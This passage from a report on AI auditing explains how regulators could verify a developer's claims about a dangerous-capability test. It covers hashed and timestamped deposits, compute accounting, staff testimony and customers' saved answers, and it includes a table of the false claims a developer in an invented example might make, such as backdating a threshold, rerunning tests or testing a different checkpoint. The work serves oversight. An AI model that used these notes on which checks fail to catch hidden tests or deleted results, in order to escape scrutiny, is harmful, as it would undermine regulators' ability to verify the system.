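*Customers' saved answers* could help close that gap. Suppose several customers stored dated answers to the same 1,000 prompts in April. A regulator with both checkpoints could rerun the prompts and see whether A's or B's answers were closer to the saved ones. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to compare models statistically for much the same purpose. It is unclear whether anyone has used customers' answers to disprove a developer's dates.

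Cloud and electricity records could reveal work that the developer left out of its log. Brundage and colleagues use the term *compute accounting* for systematically tracking computing power to verify that a company used it as described. They warn that this is technically difficult, and it seems to be a proposal rather than established practice.

Compute accounting would also be much better at finding hidden training than hidden tests. If 10,000 chips trained a model for 30 days and each used one kilowatt, including cooling, they would consume 7.2 million kilowatt-hours. A trial of the break-in tasks on eight chips for ten hours would use 80 kilowatt-hours, about 0.03% of one day's training use, and normal variation would hide it. A cloud provider's bill could show that somebody rented those eight chips, but not what the chips computed, and a developer with its own data centre would have no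 such bill.

*Staff testimony* can cover events that left no record. The investigators at OpenAI interviewed nine researchers in some depth, and their answers helped to explain how the company had assembled its data. Brundage and colleagues want protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. The dispute over the three dismissed researchers shows why protection is needed. According to Zvi, OpenAI's ostensible reason for dismissing them was that they had improperly shared information in an outside collaboration on safety. Whether or not the company was right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

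Courts can compel testimony and internal documents that evaluators can only request. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The lawsuit may eventually reveal dated records that no evaluator has seen.

### A schedule for the invented example

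The developer in the invented example could have made most of its claims checkable by depositing evidence as it worked. The schedule below assumes that it had actually approved the threshold by 1 March, and adds the test of B that the developer skipped.

| Date | What to hash and stamp | Where to lodge it |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February, the day before training | Dataset 7, the training code and the settings; the starting weights and data order follow from the dataset's hash | Hashes with the regulator; tokens from two outside timestamp authorities |
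| Every Friday | The head of the training log, which covers the hash of every checkpoint from that week | Independent witnesses, who countersign it |
| 17 February | Dataset 8, before the first training step that uses it; its hash gives a new data order | The training log, with an extra countersigned head that day |
| 1 March | The approved threshold and the minutes of the approval | A qualified timestamp service; the full text with the regulator, or an encrypted copy with the key held by a custodian |
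| 3 March | The signed manifest and lineage record of A | The witnessed log; the root hash with the regulator |
| 9 March | The test plan, with the root hash of A, the threshold's hash, the safeguards, the grader and the number of runs | The witnessed log, and the outside body that holds the tasks |
| 10 March | The start of each run before the tasks are opened, then its transcripts and score; a new public random value sets the model's random choices | The witnessed log, with a countersigned head after the last run |
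| 28 March | The signed manifest and lineage record of B, with A as its parent | As for A |
| 29 March to 1 April | A plan and results for B, with new tasks and the same threshold | As for the test of A |
| 2 April | The system card, with B's root hash and all scores; the instructions and filters around the model | The regulator, a public log and a web archive |

Hashing and timestamping would cost very little, but the developer would have to keep A and B and renew the timestamps. The main drawback would be delay, because staff could not start a test until the witnesses had countersigned the plan. If B reached the threshold on 31 March, the developer would also have to add safeguards or postpone the release.

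Because the outside body holds the tasks, it learns when the developer first sees them and how often the developer asks for them. If the developer writes its own tasks, no outsider has that information.

### What would expose each false claim?

| False claim | Evidence against it | Who must hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "We set the threshold on 1 March" | The earliest stamped copy dates from 12 March | The regulator, the timestamp service or the log's witnesses |
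| "It was our only threshold" | Other commitments for the same test, which the developer never opened | A monitor of the log, or recipients who compare what they received |
| "A completed 18 tasks" | Transcripts that give a different score, or a repeat of the test | An outside grader, or a regulator with access to A |
| "We ran the test once" | Five requests for the tasks, or five logged starts | The body that holds the tasks, or a monitor of the log |
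| "Nobody tried the tasks before we filed the plan" | An earlier release of the tasks, or an employee's account | The body that holds the tasks, or staff |
| "We tested the model that we released" | The test record contains A's root hash, or customers' answers match B | The outside tester, customers, or a regulator with both checkpoints |
| "We trained A only on dataset 7" | The log no longer matches its countersigned head, or repeated training from 17 February gives different weights | The witnesses, or a regulator with the data and checkpoints |
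| "The test took place in March" (it took place in November) | The transcripts do not depend on the random value from March | An outsider who can repeat some of the tasks on A |

The check in the first row works only if the developer was required to lodge its threshold. Otherwise, the developer could admit that it got a timestamp on 12 March but claim that it wrote the text on 1 March, and the regulator's lack of an earlier copy would not disprove this. If a law or contract required the developer to lodge the threshold before the test, a missing copy would itself be a breach.

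In the original version of the example, the developer lodged nothing. If it kept both checkpoints, a regulator could run the break-in tasks on B to find out whether the released model reached the threshold, whatever the dates on the files. To date the threshold, the regulator would have to rely on e-mails, backups and the memories of those who attended the 1 March meeting. If staff had run the test five times on the company's own machines and deleted four sets of results, the regulator might never find out unless a member of staff told it.
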